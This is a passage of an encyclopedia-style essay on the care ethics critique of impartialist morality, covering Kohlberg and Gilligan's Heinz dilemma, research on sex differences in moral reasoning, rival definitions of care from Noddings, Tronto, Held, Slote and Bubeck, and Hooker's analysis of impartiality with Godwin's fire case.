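# The care ethics critique of impartialist morality

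## Gilligan, Kohlberg and the origins of care ethics

Care ethics is a family of moral views on which meeting the needs of particular others within relationships is central to morality. To care for someone is, roughly, to notice what that person needs and see that the need is met. Care ethics took shape in American psychology and philosophy around 1980, and its two founding books are *In a Different Voice* (1982), by the psychologist Carol Gilligan, and *Caring* (1984), by the philosopher Nel Noddings. Care ethicists set their view against impartialism, the view that morality is, at its most basic level, a matter of giving everyone's interests or claims equal consideration. Roughly, this means giving nobody's interests extra weight because of who the person is. Utilitarians are impartialists, since they ask which act does the most good and count each person's good equally. Kantians, who look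 for principles that anyone could act on, are usually impartialists too.

### Kohlberg's six stages

The dispute began with Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral maturity. Kohlberg, a psychologist at the Harvard Graduate School of Education, told people short stories in which two moral norms conflict, asked what the character ought to do, and then pressed them for reasons. He judged their moral development by the structure of those reasons. His main evidence came from 84 boys he worked with for more than twenty years, according to Lancaster University's *Feminist Ethics*. He described six stages of development and claimed that people pass through them in a fixed order.

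At the preconventional level, a child obeys to escape punishment (stage one) and later bargains for what he wants (stage two). At the conventional level, being good means pleasing or helping others and earning their approval (stage three), and then obeying the law and maintaining the social order (stage four). People who reach the postconventional level treat law as a social contract (stage five) and finally judge by universal ethical principles (stage six).

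Gilligan (1985), in *In a Different Voice*, a reprint of the essay that opened the debate, reports that Kohlberg put universal principles at the top because he saw each stage as a more adequate way of constructing a moral problem than the one before. His reasoning seems to be that a person at a later stage can judge what a person at an earlier stage takes for granted. Someone at stage three can weigh the feelings of the people around her, but she has no way to decide between two groups who want opposite things. At stage four, the law settles such conflicts, but a person who treats the law as the last word cannot ask whether it is just. Universal principles of justice give her a standard for assessing the claims of both individuals and society, whatever her own needs or her neighbours' values. On this view, the sequence ends with principles that hold for everyone.

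Kohlberg's scale depends on a prior view of what morality is. Kuhse, Singer and colleagues (1997) point out in *Partial and impartial ethical reasoning in health care professionals* that Kohlberg held justice to be the fundamental principle of morality, and so wrote dilemmas about competing rights, which draw out talk of fairness and duty. If he was right about justice, his scale measures moral maturity; otherwise it measures progress in one kind of moral thinking, and scoring more interviews could not reveal the mistake.

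Girls and women tended to score at the third of Kohlberg's six stages. In a study of high-school students that Gilligan and Kohlberg published with two colleagues in 1971, the girls' answers scored mostly at stage three and the boys' more often at stage four. Kohlberg expected women to move up once they faced problems that reached beyond their own relationships. Gilligan thought it paradoxical that tact, gentleness and awareness of other people's feelings, which Americans regarded as goodness in women, also kept them at stage three.

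### Jake, Amy and the druggist

In the best known of Kohlberg's stories, a man named Heinz has a dying wife and cannot afford the drug that would save her. The druggist refuses to lower his price. Should Heinz steal the drug? Gilligan (2005), in *Images of Relationship*, a reprint of the second chapter of her 1982 book, compares the answers of two eleven-year-olds from the same school class, Jake and Amy. (Both took part in a study of Gilligan's own, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* places them in Kohlberg's.)

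Jake is sure that Heinz should steal the drug to save his wife. He reasons that a life is worth more than money because the druggist can earn his thousand dollars later from someone else, but Heinz cannot get his wife back. Jake thinks Heinz should steal it even if he does not love her. He accepts that the law forbids theft, but says that "laws have mistakes" and that a judge would probably agree that Heinz did right. Jake calls the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans", and he expects anyone who reasons properly to reach the same answer.

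Amy says that Heinz should not steal the drug and that his wife should not die either. She suggests that he might borrow the money. If he steals, she says, he may go to jail, and his wife might get sicker again with nobody to get more of the drug. She thinks that Heinz and the druggist could find another way if they talked long enough, and that the druggist should give Heinz the drug and let him pay later. The interviewer keeps repeating the question, apparently taking her replies for evasions, and Amy grows less and less sure of herself.

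On Kohlberg's scale, Jake scores between stages three and four, and his ability to separate morality from law suggests he is moving towards the principled level. Amy scores a full stage lower, between two and three. On this scoring, she looks dependent on others, unable to reason systematically about law or morality, and naive about what talking can achieve.

In Gilligan's rereading, Amy and the interviewer emphasize different parts of the question. The interviewer was asking whether Heinz should steal the drug or do nothing. Amy assumed that he must do something for his wife, and was considering whether *stealing* was the thing to do. This reading makes her replies coherent. She considers what happens to the people in the story later, asks what theft would do to a sick woman who will go on needing her husband, and faults the druggist for failing to respond to someone he could save. Jake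 treats the dilemma as a conflict between life and property that logic can settle, while Amy sees a broken relationship that the people in it have to repair.

A defender of Kohlberg could fairly reply that in the story the druggist has already refused, so proposing more talk changes the facts, and that Amy never says what Heinz should do if the talk fails. This is a real gap in her solution to the puzzle, but Kohlberg offered his scale as a measure of moral maturity. Outside a puzzle, looking for a third course before choosing between theft and a death is hardly immature. What counts as a good answer can also depend on facts that the story omits. Vanessa Siddle Walker and John Snarey, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, suggest that the resolution shifts if Heinz is Black, given how American police and courts treat Black men. In that case, Amy's worry about jail looks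 sensible.

Gilligan says she chose Amy to raise a question of interpretation, because the existing categories fail to capture Amy's answers. She says she did not mean Amy to exemplify a difference between the sexes, and one girl's interview proves little about girls in general.

### Gilligan's own interviews

Gilligan wanted to hear people think about real choices rather than the invented ones Kohlberg had asked about. She first planned to interview Harvard students who faced the Vietnam draft. After President Nixon ended the draft and the Supreme Court legalised abortion in 1973, she turned to pregnant women who were deciding what to do, as she told KPBS in *Kyoto Prize winner reflects on career centering women's voices* (2026). By her account in NYU Skirball's *Disrupting the Story* (2026), she wrote the first paper at her kitchen table in the winter of 1975, convinced that no one was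 interested.

Abortion and pregnancy counselling services referred twenty-nine women to Gilligan's study. They differed in race and social class, and Gilligan's data record, *Abortion Decision Study, 1975-1976*, gives their ages as 15 to 33. In the first three months of pregnancy, each woman discussed her alternatives, her reasons for and against each, the people involved and how the decision affected her view of herself. She then answered three of Kohlberg's standard dilemmas. A second interview followed at the end of the next year. Twenty-one of the women chose abortion, four had the baby, one miscarried and three remained in doubt.

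In these conversations Gilligan heard a moral vocabulary that Kohlberg's categories did not cover. The women spoke of selfishness and responsibility, and saw the moral problem as how to exercise care and avoid hurt. She arranged their answers in her own sequence of three levels. At the first level a woman thinks about her own survival. At the second she equates goodness with caring for others, often at her own expense. At the third she counts herself among the people she must not hurt, and judges by a principle of nonviolence. One seventeen-year-old, moving out of the first level, had wanted a baby because she was lonely. When she considered what a child would require of her, she came to see this wish as selfish and chose an abortion as the responsible course. Gilligan's disagreement with Kohlberg was not simply about whether moral judgments should be particular or universal, since her sequence,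 like his, ends in a universal judgment. The woman at the third level condemns exploitation and hurt wherever they occur.

Such a study could show that there is a coherent way of moral thinking that Kohlberg's scoring misses, and a few articulate speakers are enough for that. But it could not show that women think this way more than men, because no men took part and Gilligan had drawn her categories from the same interviews she used to illustrate them. Gilligan (2017), in a later piece also titled *In a Different Voice*, concedes that the women were not a sample and calls the study "exploratory, not statistical". Her 1982 book also drew on two studies that included men, one of 25 college students and one of 144 people at nine ages. Critics still found her speakers too homogeneous. Larrabee (1993), in *An Ethic of Care*, a collection of the main papers in the debate, includes the anthropologist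 Carol Stack's report on Black migrants returning to the American South, among whom men and women shared a morality attentive to context.

Gilligan's statements about sex are in tension with each other. In the early essay she wrote of "the feminine voice" and said that its language sets the women apart from the men whom Kohlberg studied. In the book she described the difference as one of theme, and allowed that men also speak in the voice of care. She resisted readings that made sex the main point, but she never gave up the claim, which psychologists can test, that women and care go together more often than chance would predict.

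### Do men and women reason differently?

Researchers tested two questions that are easily confused: whether women score lower than men on Kohlberg's scale, and whether women reason from care more than men do, whatever their score.

In a 1984 review, Lawrence Walker brought together 108 sets of results from Kohlberg's measures and found very few sex differences. He judged that when studies used the newest scoring rules and compared men and women of equal schooling, the evidence did not show men reaching higher stages. The psychologist Diana Baumrind contested his methods, but his result challenges Gilligan's complaint that the scale marked women down, because that complaint began from their low scores. His review has no bearing on reasoning from care, since he left out studies with any measure other than Kohlberg's.

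In 2000 the psychologists Jaffee and Hyde pooled the studies of moral orientation itself in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*. They reported the results as an effect size, *d*, which is the men's average minus the women's, divided by the standard deviation (Hyde 2014). For care reasoning *d* was −0.28, a small difference in favour of women, and for justice reasoning it was 0.19, a smaller one in favour of men. If scores follow normal curves of equal spread, a gap of 0.28 puts the average woman above about 61 per cent of men, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap. The study features that Jaffee and Hyde examined explained only about a sixth of the variation between results. They concluded that the findings do not strongly support the claim that women mainly use care and men mainly use justice. A later meta-analysis of 19 studies, *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011),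 found a similar gap of 0.25 in favour of women on a related trait, and neither the participants' schooling nor the choice of test explained the variation.

Kuhse and colleagues, among them the utilitarian Peter Singer, thought researchers had been measuring the wrong contrast. Gilligan had described conventional ethics as abstract, legalistic and concerned with rights. That fits some Kantians, they argued, but utilitarians also care about preventing harm and need not be strict about rules. If utilitarianism counts as a standard moral view, the remaining contrast is between partial reasoning, which favours people one has a personal connection with when their interests compete with others', and impartial reasoning, which does not. They expected women and nurses to lean towards partial answers, and men and doctors towards impartial ones.

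Researchers mailed questionnaires to 600 doctors and 400 nurses in Australia, and 178 doctors and 122 nurses responded. Each of four dilemmas involved a choice between helping the respondent's mother and helping someone with a strong impartial claim. Respondents rated ten reasons, five of each kind, and then said whom they should help.

| Rival to the mother | Setting | At stake | Would help the mother |
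|---|---|---|---|
| A judge | Outside health care | Comfort | 41.5% |
| A medical specialist | Outside health care | Life | 89.8% |
| A saintly nun | Health care | Life | 80.6% |
| An accomplished sportswoman | Health care | Comfort | 15.0% |

The choices showed no relation to sex, occupation or questionnaire scores for masculine or feminine identity. Within one group of people, support for the mother ranged from 15 to 90 per cent depending on the situation.

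This null result is weaker than it looks, partly because seven in ten of the people approached did not reply. The researchers' preferred statistic, Lambda, measures how much knowing a person's sex improves a guess about their choice. It stays at zero as long as most men and most women choose alike, even if one majority is larger, so it could easily fail to detect a gap as small as the one Jaffee and Hyde found. The study also may not have measured care at all. Respondents had to pick one of two people, whereas Amy's approach was to refuse such a choice. Favouring one's mother over a nun is partiality, and a care ethicist may well deny that partiality is what distinguishes her view. Still, nothing in this evidence suggests two moral languages, one for each sex. The best estimate is a small average difference between the sexes and a very large overlap.

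### Why the critique survives

It might seem that this disposes of Gilligan's challenge. It does not, and the reason is clearer with her argument set out in steps:

1. Kohlberg ranks reasoning from impartial principles above reasoning from responsibilities within relationships.
2. The ranking is justified only if reasoning from responsibilities is a less adequate way of seeing moral problems.
3. People who reason as Amy does notice morally important things that people who reason as Jake does leave out.
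4. So reasoning from responsibilities is not simply less adequate, and the ranking is unjustified.

None of the argument's steps is about women, so it would be just as strong or weak if men and women reasoned from care equally often. A huge difference would not have helped it either, since the fact that many people think in a certain way does not show that they are right. The third step is the one to contest, because an impartialist can grant that Amy notices things that Jake misses and add that a good impartial reasoner would notice them too. The conclusion is also more modest than some of Gilligan's readers supposed. It counts against a scale of psychological development, and one can reject that scale while still believing that everyone's interests count equally. Care ethicists needed further philosophical arguments to refute impartialism itself.

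The small difference between men and women weakens one explanation of why moral philosophers neglected care, that they were men and men do not think that way, since many men evidently do. A better explanation is based on who did the caring. Gilligan remarked to KPBS that women, often women of colour, still do most of the looking after children and old people. Most moral philosophers did little of this work, so it would not be surprising if they had little to say about it. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman offered a similar explanation in 1987, suggesting that care may be *symbolically* feminine, meaning that people associate it with women whether or not women reason from it more than men.

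The philosophers who built on Gilligan's work, or arrived independently at similar views, mostly argued from the practice of caring. Sara Ruddick had already described the kinds of thought that raising children demands in her 1980 article "Maternal Thinking", and she held that men as well as women can be mothers in her sense. Noddings analysed caring as a relation to which both the one-caring and the cared-for contribute. Annette Baier drew on David Hume, who based morality on cultivated feeling, and proposed trust as the central moral concept. Eva Kittay, in *Love's Labor* (1999), started from the care of severely disabled people and asked what a just society owes to those who provide it. Joan Tronto, a political scientist, examined who does the caring and who can leave it to others. Virginia Held argued that care is the most basic moral value and extended it to politics and international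 relations in *The Ethics of Care* (2006). Michael Slote equates care with a motive of empathy and traces the idea to male as well as female philosophers; his version of the theory is strictly neutral about gender.

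## What care ethicists mean by care

Care ethicists disagree about what care is. Slote treats it as a motive, Tronto as a kind of work, and Noddings as a relation that one person cannot complete alone. The disagreement affects how strongly care ethics challenges impartialism, since most impartialists would readily recommend a kind motive.

### Noddings's caring relation

Noddings begins with a pair of people, whom she calls the one-caring and the cared-for. These are roles in a particular encounter, and adult friends swap them regularly. Noddings, in *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, sets out what has to happen between a carer, A, and another person, B:

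1. A attends openly to B and finds out what B is going through.
2. A's motives shift towards the need that B expresses.
3. B acknowledges A's effort in some way.

Noddings first called the carer's attention *engrossment*. The carer should put her own plans and judgments aside for a while and take in what the other person feels. This differs from imagining oneself in the other person's place, because someone who asks "How would I feel in such a situation?" may learn only about herself. In *Caring*, Noddings imagines having lunch with a colleague she has little respect for. He begins to talk about his time in the wartime navy and how his feelings about it led him to teaching. She knows she would have behaved differently, but for a moment she feels what he says he felt. Her opinion of his work stays the same, but she is now prepared to care for him.

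Noddings considers how a carer could know that she has understood the cared-for correctly, and replies that engrossment is at bottom a matter of feeling rather than knowledge. She compares it to a pain in the mouth, which I may mistake for toothache even though I am certainly in pain. But this shows only that the carer really has a feeling. The cared-for needs that feeling to match his own, and the carer can be quite wrong about whether it does. Engrossment is better understood as a way of attending to him that makes her more likely to understand him.

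Noddings calls the shift in A's motives *motivational displacement*. The carer's energy goes to the other person's needs and projects, though she does not have to adopt his aims. If she disapproves of what he wants or cannot afford it, she looks for a way to refuse that preserves the relation. She also goes on thinking, as when a mother first comforts her crying baby and then works out what is wrong. Noddings worries that a carer can become so absorbed in working things out that she cares about the problem and loses sight of the person.

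The cared-for can acknowledge care without giving thanks. A baby smiles and wriggles, a patient sighs with relief, or a student happily pursues a topic his teacher suggested without mentioning it to her. The cared-for earns no moral credit for responding. But Noddings holds that without any response there is no caring relation, although the carer deserves credit for trying. Part of her reason is practical, since people who get nothing back tend to wear out. In her retelling of the myth of Ceres, the goddess who makes the fields fertile stops tending the earth when she believes it has turned against her.

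### Natural and ethical caring

A parent who gets up for a crying baby usually does so because she wants to comfort it, without consulting a principle. Noddings calls this *natural caring*. It can fail when the carer is tired or dislikes the person who needs her, and then she has to make a moral effort, which Noddings calls *ethical caring*. Van Dijke, van Nistelrooij and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engaging otherness* that she asks herself how she would respond if she were at her best as a carer. Noddings borrows an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which a woman dislikes her daughter-in-law, realises that she is prejudiced, and makes herself look at the younger woman afresh.

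For Noddings, the carer forms an ethical ideal of her best self from memories of caring well for other people and of how much she wanted others to receive and understand her. This ideal can move her when inclination does not. On this view, I should act well even towards someone I do not care about, because I care about being a person who cares.

A critic might say that Noddings's account replaces the other person's need with the carer's self-image. Noddings replies that concern for one's ethical self grows out of caring for others and goes beyond self-interest. This meets the charge of selfishness, but the reason to help still depends on what sort of person the carer wants to be and on her memories of care. Noddings points out that none of us would have survived without some natural caring, but people who received very little of it have less to guide them.

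### What empathy does, and how it fails

Most care ethicists think a carer needs to feel with the other person to some extent. Wrage (2022) observes in *Caring animals and care ethics* that some call this feeling sympathy and others empathy, but that all want it to centre on the other person's needs. According to *Nel Noddings, the ethics of care and education*, Noddings preferred "sympathy" by 2002 because she thought "empathy" suggested projecting oneself into someone else. She eventually dropped "engrossment" too, because readers confused it with infatuation.

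Empathy alerts the carer to a need and moves her to act, but care ethicists have closely studied how it can go wrong. A nurse who imagines herself in a patient's bed may give the patient what she would want. Van Dijke and colleagues report that people also empathize more readily and accurately with those who seem familiar, and prejudice makes this bias worse. Noddings's remedy is receptive attention. The feminist philosopher Diana Meyers thinks this is not enough, because a carer can know what someone is going through now without knowing what it means to him. She recommends *broad empathy*, which means trying to understand what it is like to be that person over a whole life and usually takes a good deal of contact. Even broad empathy may not remove prejudices that people absorb from their culture without noticing. Andries Baart, a Dutch philosopher who spent seven years studying pastoral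 workers in poor neighbourhoods, wants professionals to spend time in their clients' surroundings with no agenda of their own.

Accurate empathy can also do harm. Held (2006) points out in *The Ethics of Care* that a sensitive person can use what she senses to hurt someone more effectively, and that excessive empathy can lead a carer to deny herself too much. Held concludes that feelings need reflection and education before they can guide anyone. Wrage thinks that care ethicists ask for too much reflection. Parents mostly respond to their children without examining their reasons, and they learn from the child's reaction whether they got it right. She argues that, for the same reason, many animals who look after their young can be moral carers. She is right about ordinary parental care, but parents can learn from a child's reaction only if they are willing to notice it.

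### Care as work

Tronto and her co-author Berenice Fisher define care much more broadly, as whatever people do to maintain and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible (Tronto 2008, *Defining Care*, an excerpt from her 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*). This world includes the things around us as well as our own bodies and selves, so tuning a piano can be care. Tronto rejects the idea that care has to take place between two people, typically a mother and her child. She cites a survey in which mothers had sole charge of their children in only five of 186 non-industrial societies.

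Tronto and Fisher divide care into four phases, which Tronto matches with four virtues. Suppose that some people with AIDS are too ill to shop. Someone has to notice this, which is *caring about* and calls for attentiveness. Next comes *taking care of*, when someone accepts responsibility and finds the food, money and volunteers. A volunteer who brings a meal is *care-giving*, and needs competence. Finally, in *care-receiving*, the person responds, and a responsive carer considers the position of others as they themselves see it. (Noddings uses "caring-about" differently, for concern about people one does not meet.)

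The last phase of care in Tronto's account, the recipient's response, can reveal a mistake in the earlier ones. A volunteer in a hurry might spoon-feed a disabled person who would rather feed herself. The volunteer recognizes her need to eat but overlooks her dignity. Tronto and Noddings both consider the recipient's response essential, Tronto because it shows whether the work has met the need, and Noddings because it is part of what makes the encounter a caring relation at all.

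Held objects that Tronto and Fisher's definition would count retail sales, house building and commercial cleaning as care. Tronto excludes production, play and creative activity, but Held finds this odd too, since looking after a child is often playful. Tronto can reply that an activity's aim decides whether it is care. A dance therapist's dancing, for example, is creative but is done to help a patient. This reply answers the objection about playful parents but not the one about retail sales, because a shopkeeper could say that he too helps to maintain the world.

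Diemut Bubeck's definition is far narrower. For her, one person cares for another by meeting a need that the other could not possibly meet himself, and face-to-face interaction is a crucial part of this. Cooking for a small child is therefore care, but a wife who cooks for a husband who could cook for himself is providing a service. Bubeck does not require any emotional bond, and on her definition nobody can care for herself. Daniel Engster, whose definition the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, drops the requirement that people meet. He counts as care whatever we do to help individuals meet vital biological needs, develop or keep basic capabilities, and avoid needless suffering, so that they can function in society. His definition allows for paid care and self-care, and does not require affection either.

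Held thinks Bubeck's account fails because it leaves out motive. She gives the example of someone who feeds, clothes and hugs a child while secretly wishing the child dead. On Bubeck's view, Held says, this person's work has as much moral worth as an affectionate carer's. The example shows that motives matter morally, but it does not quite show that they belong in the definition of care. Bubeck could say that both people care for the child and that one has a horrible motive. To deny that the hostile person is caring, Held needs a further reason, which is that she regards care as a value as well as an activity.

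### Held's practice and Slote's motive

Held says that care is both a practice and a value. A practice is more than a series of actions because it has standards. Woodcutting, for example, involves doing the work effectively, not just hacking at a tree. Bringing up children and nursing the sick also have standards, and we can criticise the way people do them for lacking trust, sensitivity or mutual concern. Because many of these practices developed under men's domination of women, Held does not simply endorse them as they are, but uses the value of care to judge and improve them.

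Care as a value belongs mainly to relations between people. Held argues that two people can each have a virtuous character and still have a hostile relationship that helps neither of them. On her view, a caring person has to be able to take part in caring relations, just as a swimmer has to be able to swim. A well-meaning person who never notices what other people feel is only trying to be caring.

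Slote thinks care lies in the carer's empathic motives, and he bases the rest of morality on those motives too. One objection is that well-meaning people can do great damage. Slote answers that someone who really cares about a child will find out what children need and check whether her efforts are working, so a careless parent with good intentions is less caring than she seems. This is a strong answer to the charge that judging care by motives ignores results. It works less well against Held's point that two decent people can bring out the worst in each other, because both may be trying hard.

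### Care and its neighbours

Care differs from benevolence mainly because benevolence is a disposition to want good things for others, which a person can have without meeting anyone. Held uses "care" mainly to describe relationships between people. She also denies that care is altruism, since carer and cared-for share an interest in how both of them fare. Sympathy may lead someone to care, but a person can sympathise and do nothing. Nor does caring require love. In Noddings's example, someone who helps a stranded motorist may care for them until the car is moving again and then forget them. Bubeck's distinction between care and service is more disputable. She counts doing for others what they could do themselves as service, but friends often do such things for each other, and Noddings and Held see no reason to exclude them from care.

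"Care/harm" is also a category in moral foundations theory, a psychological account of moral intuitions that Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. The category covers sensitivity to suffering and disapproval of cruelty. Someone who has never looked after anybody may score highly on it because cruelty to strangers outrages her. The score measures her intuitions, whereas care ethicists ask who meets whose needs, and how.

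### Three test cases

Three cases help show what care ethicists mean by care: a competent nurse who feels nothing for her patients, a devoted parent who smothers his child, and a donor who sends money to someone she will never meet. Some of the verdicts below are the philosophers' own, and the others follow from their definitions.

| Account | The nurse | The parent | The donor |
|---|---|---|---|
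| Noddings | Caregiving without caring | An attempt to care | Caring-about |
| Tronto | Caring work, but not care in her stricter sense | Care that goes wrong in the receiving | Taking care of |
| Held | Care work without a caring motive | Good intentions in a faulty relation | Care, if it builds some connection |
| Slote | Not care | Care, but with doubtful empathy | Care |
| Bubeck | Care | Partly care, partly service | Not care |
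| Engster | Care | Care only where it helps the child develop | Care |

Bubeck and Engster call the nurse's work care because she meets her patients' needs. Tronto discusses a similar person, who checks vital signs in a nursing home and thinks of it only as a job. She accepts that this is caring work, but generally reserves the word "care" for cases in which the activity and the disposition go together. Noddings says that some caregivers do not care, and cites Nurse Ratched in *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, although Ratched is cruel and this nurse is merely cold. Whether this nurse cares in Noddings's sense depends on what it means to say that she feels nothing. Noddings says that the receptive state need not be emotional, so a calm nurse who listens closely and responds to what she hears might well qualify, while one who reads the chart and never takes in the patient would not. That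 nurse may still learn to care by doing the work, as Noddings thinks most people do.

The smothering parent has plenty of feeling. Slote could call him caring, or could say he lacks empathy because he has not noticed that his child wants to be left alone. Held looks at the relation between parent and child. A good one includes *mutual autonomy*, an understanding about how much time and how many decisions they will share, and this parent does not allow it. For Noddings, he fails at the start if he projects his own fears onto the child instead of receiving the child's. The child's response alone cannot show whether he is caring well, since a child who has never known anything else may respond with delight. On Bubeck's definition, much of what the parent does is service, because the child could do it himself. Engster would object that it stops the child from developing his abilities.

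For the donor, the main issue is whether care requires contact. Noddings says that the donor cares about people but does not care for them, because the recipients usually cannot respond to her and she has to trust an organisation to do the caring. Tronto classes giving money as taking care of a need. Somebody still has to buy and cook the food, and she thinks that people who treat the money as the whole of care undervalue this work. Bubeck requires face-to-face contact, so she does not count the donor's giving as care, though she wants governments to fund the people who provide it. Held and Slote extend care further, and how strongly it obliges us to distant people is a separate dispute.

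These disagreements are partly about words, and "care" can be defined differently for different purposes. Bubeck's definition may suit a hospital manager planning shifts, since patients need washing whatever their nurses feel. But it would be little help if she wanted to know why patients who are clean and well fed feel that nobody cares about them.

### A motive or a relation?

One practical difference between the two views is how much authority they give the recipient. If care is a motive, a father can know from his own feelings that he cares, and his daughter's complaint shows at most that he is doing it badly. If care is a relation, her complaint bears directly on whether there is care between them. Noddings finds the same contrast among teachers. Some decide before they meet their students what everyone must learn, and then work conscientiously for the students' good. Others, who also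 want the best for their students, listen first and adjust at least some of what they teach to what the students say they need.

Tronto has a political reason for resisting the view that care is a motive. If we think of care as a feeling, it is easy to sentimentalise it as something women naturally have, and to forget to ask who does the work and with what resources. Held shares this worry.

The relational view also has trouble with people who cannot respond to care. A carer may do everything well for a person in a coma, yet on Noddings's account no caring relation exists between them. It seems harsh to make the carer's success depend on something neither of them can control. Noddings can say that the carer deserves full credit for her effort, and that the missing response is a real loss, though nobody's fault. Held is more lenient and says that such a carer may be trying to form a relation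 or may have to imagine one. But an imagined relation exists only in the carer's mind, so in these cases Held comes close to saying that the carer's attitude is enough.

Someone who sees care as a virtue could try to incorporate the relational view. Howard Curzer, whose work Held discusses, defines a caring person as someone disposed to make and maintain the right relationships with the right people. Held answers that we are born into many of our most important relationships rather than making them. We may need to judge whether to repair or leave them before we can say much about anyone's character.

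Held's answer is a good one against a theory that evaluates only character, but impartialists need not hold such a theory. They can agree that two good people can have a bad relationship, and explain that it is bad because it makes their lives worse, since impartialists already count both people's interests. To show that impartialists have missed something, a care ethicist would have to show that being someone's parent or friend gives a person reasons to act that remain after everyone's interests have been considered equally.

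## What impartiality is, and whether anyone can achieve it

Whether there are such reasons depends on what equal consideration involves, which philosophers have understood in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses one of the broadest accounts, by Bernard Gert. On his definition, a person is impartial in a certain respect, with regard to a certain group, if and only if her actions in that respect do not depend at all on which members of the group gain or lose by them. A claim that someone is impartial must therefore specify in what respect and towards whom.

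The encyclopedia's example is a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She is impartial in caring for her children if she does not favour one of them, and impartial in hiring if she does not favour one applicant for reasons unconnected with the job. She judges the applicants on merit but cares for her children regardless of merit. She can be impartial in both ways and still do far more for her own children than for the neighbours'.

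Suppose her daughter applies for the post. The professor may spend her own evenings helping her daughter prepare, but the post is not hers to give. The philosopher John Cottingham compares officials who favour their relatives to someone who gives his child another person's bicycle.

Impartiality in Gert's sense is not always good. A father who has promised an heirloom to one of his two sons and then tosses a coin for it is impartial between them, but he breaks his promise. The definition also seems to exclude too much. A firm that pays its most productive workers more takes account of who gets the money, but it may still be treating its workers impartially. For this reason Brad Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, prefers to start from the rules that people follow.

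### Hooker's three levels

Hooker distinguishes between applying moral rules impartially, using impartial benevolence as a direct guide to action, and assessing the rules themselves from an impartial standpoint.

Someone applies a rule impartially if she goes only by the distinctions the rule draws. In Hooker's example, Ivan has to reward people in proportion to their contributions to a joint enterprise. Deciding what counts as a large contribution takes some judgment, and Ivan ranks strength above planning because he likes strong people. His ranking may be reasonable, but he has not applied the rule impartially. People can apply even a rule of partiality impartially, or fail to. If I think everyone should put friends first, but blame my rival for doing so, I am not applying my rule impartially.

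Impartial benevolence as a direct guide is far more demanding. A person who used it for every decision would keep giving away her money until the recipients gained barely more than she lost. She would give up both kidneys and her heart to save three strangers, and divert her employer's money to Oxfam if she could get away with it. Hooker finds this absurd. He thinks impartial benevolence should guide the head of the United Nations' food programme, but that even she may not murder or defraud anyone for the general good.

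The remaining level concerns how rules are chosen. Hooker imagines Stephan, who wants everyone to accept a moral code because it will benefit his group. Stephan may apply the code with perfect fairness, but he was partial in choosing it. An impartial assessor would give no extra weight to benefits for herself or her friends. She might still choose rules that let parents favour their children, which is the idea behind the two-level view.

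Hooker and the care ethicists agree that impartial benevolence is a bad guide to family life, but they disagree about whether rules for families need an impartial justification.

### The equal-weight rule

Hooker takes equal concern to mean that a benefit or harm to one person has the same moral importance as a benefit or harm of the same size to anyone else. This yields a simple rule for choosing between acts:

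Choose the act *a* for which *w*₁*b*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*b*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ(*a*) is largest, where *w*₁ = *w*₂ = … = *w*ₙ.

Here *b*₁(*a*) is the benefit of the act to the first person, which is negative if the act harms her, and *w*₁ is the weight given to her benefits. If everyone has the same positive weight, the weight does not affect the ranking of acts, so following the rule means producing the greatest total benefit. An agent is partial if she gives people different weights because of their relationship to her.

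Not all unequal weights are partial in this way. Hooker imagines someone who writes no songs and knows no songwriters, but who judges moral rules mainly by how they affect the best songwriters. This assessment is *agent-neutral*, meaning that its weights do not depend on who is choosing, but it still lacks equal concern. The same is true of views that give extra weight to people who are badly off. Hooker used to reject these views as partial, but he has withdrawn that objection because he no longer thinks that impartiality alone can settle which agent-neutral distinctions matter.

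The most notorious application of the equal-weight rule comes from William Godwin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) describes as the founder of philosophical anarchism. In 1793 he imagined a fire from which a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write *Telemachus*, or a chambermaid. Godwin says that the rescuer should save the archbishop, because the book will make thousands of readers better and happier. He adds that this would be true even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's wife or mother, because the pronoun "my" has no "magic" that could overturn the truth.

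To illustrate the effect of the weights, suppose that rescue is worth 40 units to whoever gets out and the book is worth one unit to each of 1,000 readers. Everyone except the mother has a weight of 1.

| Case | Value of saving the archbishop | Value of saving the chambermaid | Who is saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book; equal weights | 1,040 | 40 | Archbishop |
| Book; she is the rescuer's mother, weight 10 | 1,040 | 400 | Archbishop |
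| Book; she is the rescuer's mother, weight 30 | 1,040 | 1,200 | Mother |
| No book; equal weights | 40 | 40 | Either |
| No book; she is the rescuer's mother, weight 2 | 40 | 80 | Mother |

A man who gives his mother's good ten times the weight of a stranger's must still let her die. He may save her only if the weight is at least 26, and that figure rises with the number of readers. No fixed weight can therefore support the view that a son should save his mother however many people would enjoy the book. The cases without the book test partiality better, because the two lives are then equally valuable to everyone else. In those cases, equal weights give the son no reason to prefer his mother unless we count his own grief, and any extra weight breaks the tie in her favor.

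Fixed weights also have trouble accounting for permissions. Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, suggests that you may give two units of happiness to an old friend when you could have given five to a stranger. Giving your friend's happiness a weight of 3 would allow this, but it would also forbid you to help the stranger instead, and Lange means only that you *may* favour your friend.

Most defenders of partiality accept that it has limits. Hooker thinks it would be wrong to give your mother an extra minute of happy life if you could give a stranger an extra decade. This is a very safe example, because a decade contains more than five million minutes. It rules out only counting your mother's happiness more than about five million times as much as a stranger's. Hooker admits there is a large grey area between the clear cases.

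Some impartialists reject the equal-weight rule. Suppose a lifeguard can save either one swimmer or five others. If she adds up the benefits, she will save the five, and the one will have no chance. On the philosopher John Taurek's view of such choices, she would show equal respect for all six by tossing a coin, which gives each a 50 per cent chance. Few philosophers have followed him, but his view is clearly impartial. Kantians may also doubt that Godwin treats the chambermaid as an equal when he sacrifices her to a book's future readers. An argument against adding up benefits is therefore not by itself an argument against impartialism.

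### Universality, generality and equal respect

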